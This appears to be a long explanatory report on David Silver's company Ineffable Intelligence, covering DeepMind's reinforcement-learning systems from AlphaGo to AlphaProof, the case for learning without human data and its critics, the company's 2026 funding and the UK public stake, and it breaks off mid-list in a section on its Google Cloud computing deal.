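# Ineffable Intelligence: David Silver's reinforcement-learning company

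## Silver's research at DeepMind, from AlphaGo to AlphaProof

Ineffable Intelligence is a London AI company that wants to build a "superlearner", a system that would discover all knowledge from its own experience. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by the company's investors Huang and Lin, describes a system that would use no human data and a goal of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across most fields. David Silver founded the company in November 2025, after more than a decade at the AI laboratory DeepMind building systems that needed less and less human help. The company's plan is an extrapolation from those systems.

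Silver wrote his doctoral thesis on computer Go at the University of Alberta, finishing in 2009 under the supervision of Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning (RL). Silver joined DeepMind full-time in 2013 and led its RL research. He also holds a chair at University College London.

### How reinforcement learning works

RL trains a system, called the agent, to earn more of a numerical reward by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the situation and picks an action, and its environment, which is whatever it acts on, returns a new situation and a reward. A rule called the reward function determines the reward from what happens. In Go, an action is placing a stone, and the reward is +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, given only at the end of the game. In an Atari video game, the reward is the points scored.

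Rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them, so the agent aims at a discounted sum of everything to come:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ (the discount) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) sets γ to 0.997 for Atari games. At that setting, a point 100 steps away is worth about 0.74 of a point now, and a point 1,000 steps away about 0.05. For board games, the paper sets γ to 1 and only the last move brings a reward, so the sum is the result of the game.

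A value function is the agent's learned estimate of that sum from a given situation. In Go, it amounts to an estimate of who is winning. An agent with a good value function can judge a move without playing the game out, which matters a lot when a game lasts 200 moves. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy.

### AlphaGo

Go has around 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, far too many for a computer to search exhaustively. The AlphaGo of 2015 and 2016 narrowed the search with two neural networks. A policy network learned to predict the moves of human experts, and DeepMind then improved it with RL. A value network learned to predict the winner by training on games of self-play, in which a system plays against versions of itself. AlphaGo looked ahead using a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search, in which the policy network selected moves to consider and the value network helped evaluate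 the positions they led to.

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. Its best-known move was move 37 of the second game, which professional commentators at first suspected was a mistake. By DeepMind's account, the network trained on human games had put the chance of a human playing it at about one in 10,000. The search chose the move anyway, and it turned out to be strong. AlphaGo had started from human games and could still depart from human habits, so move 37 does not by itself show that human data should be discarded.

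### The AlphaGo Zero training loop

AlphaGo Zero did discard it. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, published in 2017, started from a single network with random weights and trained it entirely on its own games. One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. **The network proposes.** Given a board position, it outputs a probability p for each move and a value v, between −1 and +1, for how well the player to move is doing.
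2. **Tree search improves on the proposal.** The program runs 1,600 simulations of how play might continue. At every branch a simulation follows the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value found so far beyond that move. U is a bonus equal to c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N), where P is the network's original probability, N counts the visits to the move so far, and c is a constant. The bonus shrinks as visits pile up, so a move goes on attracting them only if the positions beyond it keep looking good.
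3. **The program plays, and the rules score the game.** It picks a move according to the visit counts, plays both sides to the end, and records the result z as +1 or −1 from the point of view of each player.
4. **Training pulls the network towards both.** It adjusts p towards π, each move's share of the search visits, and v towards z, by reducing the loss (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small penalty on large weights.

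Suppose the network rates a move at 10%, and the search (100 simulations here, for round numbers) spends 60 of them on it because the positions beyond it are better than the network had guessed. The training target for that move is now 60%. Its term in the loss is −0.6 × ln 0.10, or about 1.38, and would fall to 0.31 if the network's probability were 60%, so training pushes the probability up. If the network had also put the position at v = 0.2 and that player went on to win, the value error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and v moves up too. The next search from a similar position starts from better guesses and can spend its effort elsewhere. (The visit shares translate directly into percentages like this for the first 30 moves of a game. After that the program simply takes the most-visited move.)

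Without z, the result of the game, the network would only be learning to match a search that relies on the network's own predictions. DeepMind also let a new version take over producing training games only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the current best.

The three-day run produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. During training it rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, then began to play previously unknown variations more often. It learned "ladders", a capturing pattern that human beginners learn almost at once, surprisingly late.

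Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human moves. The imitator predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours. This is good evidence that self-play can outdo pure imitation. It isn't evidence of how self-play from scratch compares with self-play that starts from human games, which is the comparison that matters for Ineffable.

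### What the Elo ratings show

Huang and Lin, whose firm Sequoia co-led Ineffable's first funding round, tell the story in Elo points, a rating scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. They credit self-play with a leap of about 800 points before the Lee Sedol match, and the removal of human data with a rise from about 3,700 to more than 5,000. The ratings in the AlphaGo Zero paper are these:

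| Version | Began from human games? | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (beat the European champion, 2015) | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol, 2016) | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (beat top professionals 60–0 online, 2017) | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40-day run, 2017) | No | 5,185 |

The endpoints of the larger claim are right, but its explanation is wrong. AlphaGo Zero was 1,446 points stronger than AlphaGo Lee. AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm and network design as Zero but started from human games, was already 1,119 points stronger than Lee. Even the remaining 327 points don't cleanly measure how much human data held the program back, because Master also kept some handcrafted features that Zero lacked. Much of the rise seems to have come from better networks. When Silver and colleagues trained different designs on identical data, a deeper "residual"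 network added over 600 points, and merging the policy and value networks into one added roughly 600 more.

As for the 800-point leap, Huang and Lin give no source for it. The gap between AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee is 595.

AlphaGo Zero still beat Master, by 89 games to 11, after 40 days and 29 million games of self-play. This suggests that human games were unnecessary in Go, and perhaps a slight handicap. Search remained indispensable, as the final network was rated only 3,055 when it played without lookahead.

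### AlphaZero and MuZero

The next step was to remove what was specific to Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a single algorithm applied to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with almost identical settings. AlphaZero played against Stockfish and Elmo, champion programs for chess and shogi, and against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. The chess score below comes from *truth from zero* (2017), a blog post on the result.

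| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Opponent | Result over 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 won, 72 drawn, 0 lost |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 won, 2 drawn, 8 lost |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero | 60 won, 40 lost |

These short training times required a lot of hardware. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, to generate the games and another 64 to train the networks. Running 5,000 chips for nine hours is equivalent to running one chip for about five years.

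AlphaZero's algorithm was general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and nothing learned in one carried over to another. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on RL in games, likewise says that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. AlphaZero also had perfect knowledge of the rules, which it used to work out the position after each imagined move, recognise the end of a game and score it.

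MuZero, described in a 2019 paper by Schrittwieser and colleagues, learned a model to use in place of the game's rules. One part of its network turns the observed board or screen into an internal state. Another takes that state and a candidate action and predicts the next internal state and the immediate reward. A third predicts a policy and a value from the internal state. Tree search then runs entirely inside this learned model. The internal state need not resemble a board, as long as it is good for predicting rewards, values and the moves that search will favour.

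MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. It also set a record on a standard set of 57 Atari games, with a median score about 20 times that of a human tester, measured from the score of random play. MuZero worked without the rules inside its search, but the real game still supplied the rewards and the legal moves in the current position.

The Atari results show two weaknesses that matter outside games. MuZero played 20 billion frames of each game, more than ten years of continuous play, and it did worse than the human tester in six of the 57 games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring anything, it scored 0 against the human's 4,753. An agent that learns from reward has little to learn from until it finds some. Longer searches also helped less in Atari than in Go. In Go they kept making MuZero stronger,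 while in Atari the gains stopped at around 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues tentatively attribute this to a less accurate learned model.

### AlphaStar and AlphaProof

Over this series of systems, DeepMind stopped supplying human games, then features specific to Go, and then the rules, but two later systems do not fit this pattern.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game *StarCraft II*, reached grandmaster level in 2019, two years after AlphaGo Zero. It first learned to imitate replays of human games, then improved through RL. *StarCraft* players see only part of the map and choose among a vast number of possible actions at each of thousands of steps, so an agent starting from random play would hardly ever find a sensible strategy.

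AlphaProof applied AlphaZero's method to mathematics. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. The "position" is what remains to be proved, a "move" is a proof step, and Lean checks whether the proof succeeds. The team automatically translated millions of ordinary problems into Lean for the agent to practice on. Some of the resulting statements were bound to be false, and the agent spent half its attempts trying to disprove statements rather than prove them.

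In a 2025 essay, Silver and Sutton wrote that AlphaProof started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs, to which RL added about 100 million. That ratio understates the human contribution. Hubert and colleagues report in the supplement to their AlphaProof paper that the network was first pretrained on 300 billion tokens (fragments of text), then trained on 300,000 single proof steps from Mathlib, a library of human-written Lean proofs. Those steps still made up 10% of the training data during the main RL run.

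At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest of the competition. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate geometry system, it solved four of the six problems, which Google DeepMind (2024) announced as the first AI performance at silver-medal level. The AI took days, whereas human contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. On a set of past Olympiad problems, with the largest computing budget, AlphaProof solved 76% in number theory and 73% in algebra, but only 20% in combinatorics.

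### The conditions they shared

All of these systems, with or without human data, learned in settings where attempts took few resources and each had an exact measure of success, whether a win, a score or a valid proof. A Go program can lose ten million games at no cost beyond electricity, an Atari emulator restarts instantly, and Lean can reject any number of bad proofs. Silver and colleagues acknowledged part of this, writing that their method was most directly suited to two-player zero-sum games in which both players can see the whole board.

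In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) hoped that similar techniques would work on "other structured problems", such as protein folding, energy use and the search for new materials. DeepMind later made a famous advance in protein folding with AlphaFold, but AlphaFold learned from protein structures that biologists had spent decades working out in the laboratory.

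## The case for learning without human data

In April 2025, while Silver was still at DeepMind, he and Sutton published *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, which makes the argument that now guides Ineffable. The paper predicted that AI systems would soon learn mostly from data they generate themselves, by acting and observing what happens.

Silver and Sutton divide recent AI history into periods. In the "era of simulation", RL agents mastered Go, chess and Atari, which are closed problems with exact rewards, but never managed open-ended problems with vague rewards. In the "era of human data", large language models (LLMs), neural networks first trained to predict human text, could handle a far wider range of tasks. But Silver and Sutton say the field gave up an agent's ability to discover knowledge for itself. They expect the "era of experience" to combine that ability with the breadth of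 LLMs.

### Why human data might not be enough

Silver and Sutton argue in part that AI developers have used up most of the data good enough to improve an already strong system, or soon will. They write that progress from imitating human data alone is "demonstrably slowing", but they give no measurements.

They also argue that human data, however plentiful, limits what a system can learn, because it doesn't include what people have yet to discover, such as the proof of an unproved theorem. Human judgement can impose a similar limit. If a person scores an agent's proposed action before anyone has tried it, the agent cannot learn to prefer a strategy that the person undervalues. An agent trained to please Go commentators, for example, would have learned to avoid AlphaGo's move 37, which they at first suspected was a mistake.

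Silver and Sutton conclude that the data must improve as the agent does. They expect a strong agent to outgrow any fixed method of producing synthetic (machine-made) data. Self-play avoids this problem because the opponent improves at the same rate.

The argument does not fully support the claim about limits. Mathematicians learn from books that lack the theorems they later prove, so an idea is not out of reach just because it is missing from the training data. Silver and Sutton partly allow for this by saying only that imitation "in isolation" probably cannot produce superhuman intelligence across many important subjects.

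### Four features of the new agents

Silver and Sutton expect the new agents to differ from LLM assistants in four ways.

An agent would have one long stream of experience, whereas LLM conversations are usually short and little carries over from one to the next. A health agent connected to a user's wearable device could follow sleep and activity for months, see which advice worked, and change its approach. It could also accept worse results in the short term for a long-term gain.

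The agent would act on its environment and observe the results, rather than only exchanging text with people. A scientific agent might operate a telescope or control a robotic arm in a laboratory. Coding agents already do something similar when they run a program and read the error messages.

The agent's rewards would be grounded, meaning that they come from measurable events in the environment and not from a person's judgement of an action. An agent looking for stronger materials could be rewarded according to their tensile strength. People can supply grounded rewards too. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it was tasty is giving a grounded reward, because the report is based on the result of the recipe. An expert who grades the recipe without tasting the cake is only predicting that result.

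Silver and Sutton list dozens of possible signals, including profit, exam results and energy use. They also cite a hypothesis they proposed with two colleagues in 2021, that maximizing even one simple reward could produce broad intelligence if the environment is complex enough. An agent rewarded only for a shop's profit, for example, would have reason to learn forecasting, negotiation and accounting.

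Finally, the agent would plan and reason in whatever form worked best, which need not be human language. It might build a world model, which learns to predict the effects of the agent's actions. Before suggesting a gym, the health agent could predict how the suggestion would affect the user's heart rate and compare that with the predicted effect of suggesting a podcast. MuZero planned this way in games.

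Silver and Sutton support this last point with a thought experiment. An agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved past each view by testing it against the world, which an agent that only imitates them cannot do. This is a good argument for having agents run experiments, but it gives little reason to discard what people already know, since the physicists who went beyond Newton had all studied him.

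### Where Ineffable goes further

Silver and Sutton proposed agents that learn "predominantly" from experience, but they did not propose doing without human data. Their leading example, AlphaProof, started from human-written proofs. They add in a footnote that experience and human data "are not exact opposites", because a dog learns entirely from experience, but people are part of that experience.

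Huang and Lin describe a much stricter plan for Ineffable: "No pre-training. No imitation." (In pretraining, an LLM learns to predict a large body of human-made data.) The superlearner would begin with basic motor skills and rediscover language, science, mathematics and technology before going beyond them.

EQT Ventures, also an investor, cites evolution as a precedent. Evolution had no intelligence to copy and only survival as feedback, yet it produced minds that do mathematics. This shows that intelligence can arise without imitation. It is little help in estimating the time and resources needed, because evolution took billions of years and involved life across a whole planet.

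Lightspeed, which co-led the funding round with Sequoia, calls the plan "the next logical step" in a decade of removing human assumptions from AI (*Move 37, Ten Years On*, 2026). Silver's work from AlphaGo to MuZero fits that description, but AlphaStar and AlphaProof both went back to using human data for harder problems.

Sutton himself does not insist that an AI start without prior knowledge. He founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed, and the two discussed it in Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. "There's nothing wrong with prior knowledge," Sutton said. He expects people to make future robots by copying ones that already know a lot, rather than start each one from scratch. Javed was content with any amount of pretraining. Their main complaint about LLMs is that the models stop learning once people start using them. Amii's *The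 OaK Architecture* (2025) outlines Sutton's alternative, an RL design in which every component keeps learning.

Ineffable's total ban on human data is a bet that goes beyond the 2025 essay. Someone could accept nearly everything in the essay and still start with an LLM.

### What the company has disclosed

Huang and Lin say that the agent will learn from the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it", but they name no environment, reward function or algorithm and report no experiments by the company. Lightspeed's *Ineffable Intelligence* mentions "engineering environments", and Fast AI Jobs' *Member of Technical Staff, Simulated Universes* (2026) advertises a London job at the company. Both suggest that much of the training will take place in simulation. Sequoia Capital promises "the world's most powerful reinforcement learning algorithms" without describing them.

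An agent's environment limits what it can discover. Huang and Lin imagine a machine that derives the laws of physics and invents new branches of mathematics. An agent in a simulator that runs on Newton's laws may rediscover those laws, but it can't discover relativity, because the simulator doesn't include it. Mathematics is more promising, because a few rules can have consequences that the people who wrote them never foresaw, as the rules of Go did.

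Another problem is language, since agents in a shared world might invent a way to communicate, but it would not be English. To explain a discovery to people, the superlearner would have to learn a human language, either from text or by interacting with people. Learning through interaction might count as experience, as a dog's training does.

The missing reward function is at least as important. A Go program needs only a win or a loss as its reward. Huang and Lin do not explain which measure would increase when an agent invents a useful concept, or who would choose that measure.

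### Learning the learning algorithm

One published paper gives a better idea of the methods Ineffable might use. Every RL agent needs an update rule, which turns its experience into changes to its network. Researchers normally write this rule by hand. Silver's team, for example, designed AlphaGo Zero's rule to move its value estimate towards the result of the game.

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), a Google DeepMind team that included Silver, published a method in *Nature* for learning the rule instead. They call the resulting rules DiscoRL. The method has two nested loops:

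1. Many agents each act in their own environment. Besides a policy, each agent outputs extra predictions to which the researchers have assigned no meaning.
2. A second neural network, the meta-network, defines the loss that each agent tries to reduce. The loss depends on the agent's predictions and rewards, and determines how the agent changes both its policy and its predictions. All the agents share one meta-network. It starts with random weights, so at first the agents follow a random update rule.
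3. The system estimates how well the agents perform after learning in this way. It then calculates a "meta-gradient", the change to the meta-network that would have made them perform better, and applies it.
4. The loops repeat, and the meta-network gradually becomes a better teacher. Researchers can then use it to train new agents in new environments.

In ordinary RL, a person decides that one of the agent's outputs should represent expected reward, but here the outputs acquired their meanings during training. Oh and colleagues found that some predicted large rewards and others predicted how uncertain the agent would be about its future actions.

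The team produced two main rules and tested them in environments that had played no part in their discovery:

| Rule | Environments used to discover it | New environments used to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Disco57 | 57 Atari games | ProcGen (games with computer-generated levels), DMLab-30 (3D tasks), Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban |
| Disco103 | Atari, ProcGen and DMLab-30 | Crafter (a survival game), NetHack (a dungeon game) and Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) |

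The way of learning carried over to the new agents, but they still had to learn each game. Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL beat the best existing methods on some benchmarks and was competitive on others. It also improved as they increased the number, variety and complexity of environments. This was a clear advance on *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020), which reported a rule learned in toy environments that transferred to Atari, but claimed only "non-trivial performance" there.

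The lead author, Junhyuk Oh, now runs RL at Ineffable. In *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, Kahn (2026) infers from Oh's hiring that the company will try to automate RL research. Ineffable confirmed the hire but declined to comment further.

DiscoRL would suit the company's plan for two reasons. It replaces hand-written learning rules, which are themselves a form of the human knowledge the company is trying to remove. And if varied environments produce better rules, a large collection of simulated worlds could improve both the agent and the algorithm that trains it. But people still chose the games and the rewards in these experiments, and DiscoRL only improves how an agent learns to pursue a reward, not the choice of what to reward.

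### The trouble with simulators

Sutton makes some of the best arguments against a simulated universe. He and Javed defend the "big world hypothesis" that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains so many other agents. "The world is infinitely complex and any simulation of it is microscopic," Sutton said on Sequoia's podcast. A simulator will get the wear in a robot's motors wrong, and it cannot reproduce what is going on in another person's mind.

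Huang, who was interviewing them, objected that newer self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation and then adapt their systems to real roads. Javed replied that engineers must have corrected the simulator repeatedly, so the method depends on human experts. He wants agents to learn their own simulators from experience and repair them when predictions fail.

Sutton and Javed were criticizing synthetic data for LLMs. Their argument applies equally to a hand-built simulated world, although not for every subject. The Next Web notes in *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix for running out of data…* that the limits Sutton describes concern modelling people and physical systems. A simulator for chip design or formal mathematics might be accurate enough.

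Ineffable could instead train its agent in the real world, but that would be slow. A laboratory running one experiment a day would need about 13,400 years to match the 4.9 million games that AlphaGo Zero played in three days. Many laboratories could work in parallel, but some experiments take years. Silver and Sutton point out that drug trials, for example, cannot be completed overnight.

Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, considers the gap between simulation and reality a serious obstacle for AI in general. He spoke on a panel hosted by the podcaster Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. According to 张's Chinese-language report, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, the panel considered why superintelligence might still not have arrived by 2036, and Millidge answered that AI might excel on every benchmark and still fail to cross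 that gap.

### The cost of starting from nothing

Even a perfect simulator would not solve the problem of exploration. Suppose an agent earns a reward only after ten correct choices in a row, with 20 options each time. Acting at random, it will succeed about once in 10 trillion attempts (20¹⁰). If pretraining has already raised its chance of making each choice correctly to one in two, it will succeed about once in 1,000 (2¹⁰). That is often enough for RL to improve the agent a lot, whereas an agent acting at random would almost never earn a reward to learn from.

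This problem doesn't show up in Go because every game has a winner. Even two players who move at random generate a reward, and an opponent of equal strength keeps the task at about the right difficulty. By contrast, two agents writing random proofs of a hard theorem will both fail and learn little. MuZero's score of zero in *Montezuma's Revenge* is an example of an agent getting stuck in this way.

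Silver and Sutton acknowledge that human data made exploration less necessary for LLMs. They call for new exploration methods suited to the real world, but do not supply any. "A world built to teach" might be part of Ineffable's approach to exploration, if it means a world in which easy tasks lead gradually to hard ones. A person or an algorithm would have to design that sequence of tasks.

Millidge estimates that training recent LLMs on large amounts of synthetic reasoning data takes them 80% of the way to their final performance before the main RL stage begins. RL then refines a strong starting point instead of having to build behaviour from zero.

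A system that learns endlessly must also remember what it has learned. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, said in the same discussion that models begin to lose general abilities after hundreds of small updates that train them to imitate examples. RL updates change the network less, so they do less damage but also add less new knowledge. Sutton thinks this forgetting is "totally curable" with methods he and his colleagues have developed. A superlearner would have to keep learning for far longer than any game required, so it would need such a cure to work throughout.

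### The mathematics results of 2026

The obvious way to get around the exploration problem is to start with human data and then apply RL, as the leading AI companies do. In 2026, their systems made the kind of discoveries that Silver and Sutton had said were beyond human data.

*The Mathocalypse* (Scott Aaronson, October 2026) describes an OpenAI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The result implies that, for many optimization problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximations is NP-hard, so computer scientists believe no efficient method exists. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. In December an Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, with a counterexample. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace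 problem?*, published that month by Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

These results count heavily against the 2025 essay's strongest claim, that agents shaped by human-centred RL "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge", because systems that began by learning from human writing have now gone beyond it.

The mathematics results do not show that imitation was enough, since LLM developers also rely on RL. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that, from what he hears, all the companies have teams producing new RL environments. Anthropic's job listing for a *Research Engineer, Universes* advertises work on "novel training environments" for long and difficult tasks. The results may therefore support Silver's belief in RL while weakening the case for removing human data.

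An LLM that learns to prove new theorems by trial and error fits the prediction in Silver and Sutton's 2025 essay fairly well, but it is awkward for Ineffable, whose plan rules out the LLM. Silver and Sutton treated AlphaProof, which used human-written proofs, as an early sign of the era of experience, and they quoted the LLM developer DeepSeek on the power of RL.

Sutton has been more critical of LLMs than the essay was. In the September 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Richard Sutton*, he called them a dead end, while Patel argued that they could be a foundation for later learning. According to The Next Web, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy also considers improving LLMs a legitimate path, though he thinks they resemble ghosts distilled from human writing more than animals raised on experience. The 2026 proofs support Patel's and Karpathy's views, at least in mathematics.

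Silver's side can still reasonably reply that mathematics is unusually well suited to a system that combines human data with RL, because it has an enormous written record and computer programs that can check a proof exactly. In a field where the written record is thin or mistaken, human ideas might hold an agent back. LLMs may also have a limit, somewhere above the best human work, that they have not yet reached.

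Even if such a ceiling exists, Ineffable's approach succeeds only if an agent that starts with nothing overtakes one that starts with human knowledge, and does so soon enough to justify the cost. AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Master after 40 days of training, but Go has exact rules and always produces a winner. In mathematics, a similar agent would have to rediscover the subject while systems that started with human knowledge were already proving new theorems.

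## The company's founding, money, people and computing power

Geordie Rose, a Canadian serial entrepreneur and technology investor, set up Ineffable on 19 November 2025. The date comes from CorpSignals' *Ineffable Intelligence Ltd*, which copies data from Companies House, the UK business register. The first registered office was in Altrincham, near Manchester, at an address that about 1,400 companies share.

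Silver spent the months before he left DeepMind on sabbatical and never formally returned, according to Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*. DeepMind told its staff in January 2026 that he was leaving, and he became a director of Ineffable on 16 January. He told friends that he wanted to recover the "awe and wonder" of working on AI's most difficult questions. He also co-wrote the 2023 paper that introduced Gemini, Google's family of LLMs, though he has since turned away from that approach.

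In February, Rose stopped being a "person with significant control", the register's term for someone who holds a large share of a company or otherwise controls it, and in July he resigned as a director. He now calls himself a "founding advisor". A company spokesperson told Kahn in September that Rose is a friend of Silver's who helped get the company running, and that Silver does not consider him a cofounder. Rose may have handled the paperwork because Silver was still tied to DeepMind, but the spokesperson did not give that as the reason.

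### The seed round

The first cheque came from Flying Fish Partners, a Seattle venture capital firm with less than $250 million under management. GeekWire puts it four months before the main funding announcement, so around the end of 2025. Flying Fish had got to know London's AI researchers through Phaidra, a startup with former DeepMind engineers among its founders, which it backed in 2020. Heather Gorham, then at Flying Fish, contacted Silver after he published the "Era of Experience" essay in 2025. (Kahn dates her approach to early 2024 and cites GeekWire for it, but GeekWire's report on the deal places it after the essay.)

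One investor, whose firm heard the pitch early in 2026, was not persuaded. The investor remembered a half-hour Zoom call with no slides or memo, in which Silver said that even toasters could have AI in them, and was left with more questions than answers. The account comes from a Forbes report that Huxiu republished in Chinese as *分批次融资模式让AI初创公司估值虚高，员工期权价值受损* (2026). It rests on one anonymous person's memory, though the company's public statements also lack detail.

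On 27 April 2026 the investors announced a $1.1 billion seed round (a startup's first major funding) that valued Ineffable at $5.1 billion. Ashurst, Google's law firm on the deal, gives the same valuation. Sequoia and Lightspeed led the round. EQT Ventures names the other backers as Index Ventures, Nvidia, Google, DST Global, the Wellcome Trust, Bond Capital, Flying Fish, Evantic Capital, two British public bodies and some individual investors. Goodwin (2026), a law firm that advised three of the backers, describes the round as reportedly the largest seed round ever raised in Europe.

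The investors were mostly betting on Silver's record. Index Ventures' *The Superlearner* calls the deal "the ultimate people bet", and Huang and Lin at Sequoia concede that the timeline to superintelligence is uncertain. Frank Chang of Flying Fish made a more financial argument to GeekWire. He believes that LLMs cannot reach superintelligence, and that if Ineffable far surpasses them, the returns will justify even a $5 billion starting price. That argument can hold even if success is quite unlikely, so we can't infer from the size of the round that the investors think the plan will probably work.

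### Two prices for the same company

Some investors paid much less for their shares than the headline valuation implies. According to company filings cited in the Forbes report, Sequoia and others first invested $11 million at a pre-money valuation (the company's value before the new cash) of about $55 million. Roughly a month later, investors put in $1.1 billion at a pre-money valuation of $4 billion. The last two columns below are calculated from those figures and assume that the company issued no other shares in between.

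| Tranche | Raised | Pre-money valuation | Stake after both tranches | Value of stake at $5.1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $11 million | $55 million | 13.1% | $667 million |
| Second | $1.1 billion | $4 billion | 21.6% | $1.1 billion |

The $11 million bought a sixth of the company, which the second tranche diluted to 13.1%. Within weeks, the stake's value on paper had grown about 60-fold. Forbes reported that the share price rose more than 70-fold, but that figure is $4 billion divided by $55 million, which leaves out the new shares created in the first tranche. Across both tranches, investors paid $1.11 billion for about 35% of Ineffable, which implies an average valuation of $3.2 billion.

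If outside investors hold 35%, Silver can own at most 65%. CorpSignals lists a single controlling owner, a UK resident who is presumably Silver, with 75% or more. That entry dates from early 2026 and may be older than the investments, or the figure may refer to votes rather than shares.

Splitting a round this way has become common among new AI research companies, which need a lot of money for chips before they have anything to sell. Founders get a high headline valuation to show recruits, and the lead investors pay a lower average price. Employees who join after the announcement are the most likely to lose. Their options let them buy shares later at a fixed price, which Huxiu reports tends to be closer to the headline valuation than to the average. If Ineffable were sold now for $5.1 billion, the first-tranche investors would make about 60 times their money, while an employee whose options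 were priced at the headline valuation would make nothing.

Brendan Foody, chief executive of the AI company Mercor, calls the practice a scam and names Sequoia, though he says top firms in general do it. Shaun Maguire, a partner at Sequoia, replied that the criticism is unfair because the later investors chose to pay far more than the earlier ones would have accepted. Sequoia also bought Ineffable shares at the higher price, and a person familiar with the deal said it invested most of its money at that price. That weakens the charge that Sequoia left others to pay the higher price, but it does not help an employee who sees only the higher figure.

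### The British public stake

Two public bodies invested. The British Business Bank, a development bank owned by the UK government, put in $20 million through a commercial subsidiary, British Patient Capital. UKTN (2026) converts this to £14.8 million. If the bank bought at the headline price, it owns about 0.4% of Ineffable.

The other investor is the government's £500 million Sovereign AI fund, which had launched 11 days earlier, on 16 April, according to Computer Weekly's *Government funds self-learning AI company*. Ineffable was the fund's second direct investment. The amount is secret because, according to the UK government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*, such figures are commercially sensitive, but a typical investment is £1 million to £10 million. If this one was typical, the two bodies together invested between about £16 million and £25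 million, and own less than 1% of the company.

Besides providing money, the fund says it is supporting startups, including Ineffable, with visas and access to the UK's largest AI supercomputers (Sovereign AI, 2026). It does not say how much computing time Ineffable will get. The government's announcement lists six startups that will use the national supercomputer network, and Ineffable is not among them.

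Ministers gave economic and strategic reasons for investing. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, wanted to ensure that Britain "isn’t just an AI taker but an AI maker". The government hopes for breakthroughs in science, medicine and engineering, and considers home-grown AI essential to national security. George Mills of the British Business Bank spoke of helping strategically important businesses "to scale and stay in the UK".

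Neither body has announced a board seat, a veto or any requirement that Ineffable remain in Britain. A stake of under 1% would not normally bring much influence, so the government's influence over the company probably depends on the visas, the computing time and Silver's wish to stay in London. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that Silver had "the full support of the British state", but the bank states in its legal notes that the investment does not imply government endorsement of the company.

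### The Google Cloud agreement

Ineffable chose Google Cloud as its main supplier of computing power two months after the funding announcement. Google Cloud (2026) announced the agreement at its London summit on 16 June. Two trade reports covered it the same day: *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) and *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026). Kahn's September article mistakenly gives the month as July.

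Ineffable will use what Google Cloud calls one of the largest clusters of its A5X machines. These contain Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system, which links 72 graphics processors (GPUs) to work closely together. The companies have not disclosed the number of machines, the price or when the cluster will be ready. AlphaZero ran on Google's TPU chips, but the announcement mentions only Nvidia chips.

Google Cloud says that learning from experience makes "fundamentally different demands" on computers from training on a fixed dataset. The difference lies in where the data comes from. Before pretraining an LLM, a developer has already collected the text, and the chips can work through it in large batches. An RL agent has no data until it acts, so the computers must do several jobs at once:

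1. **Choosing actions.** Many copies of the agent run the neural network to decide what to do. This is inference, the same kind of work that a chatbot does when it answers a question.
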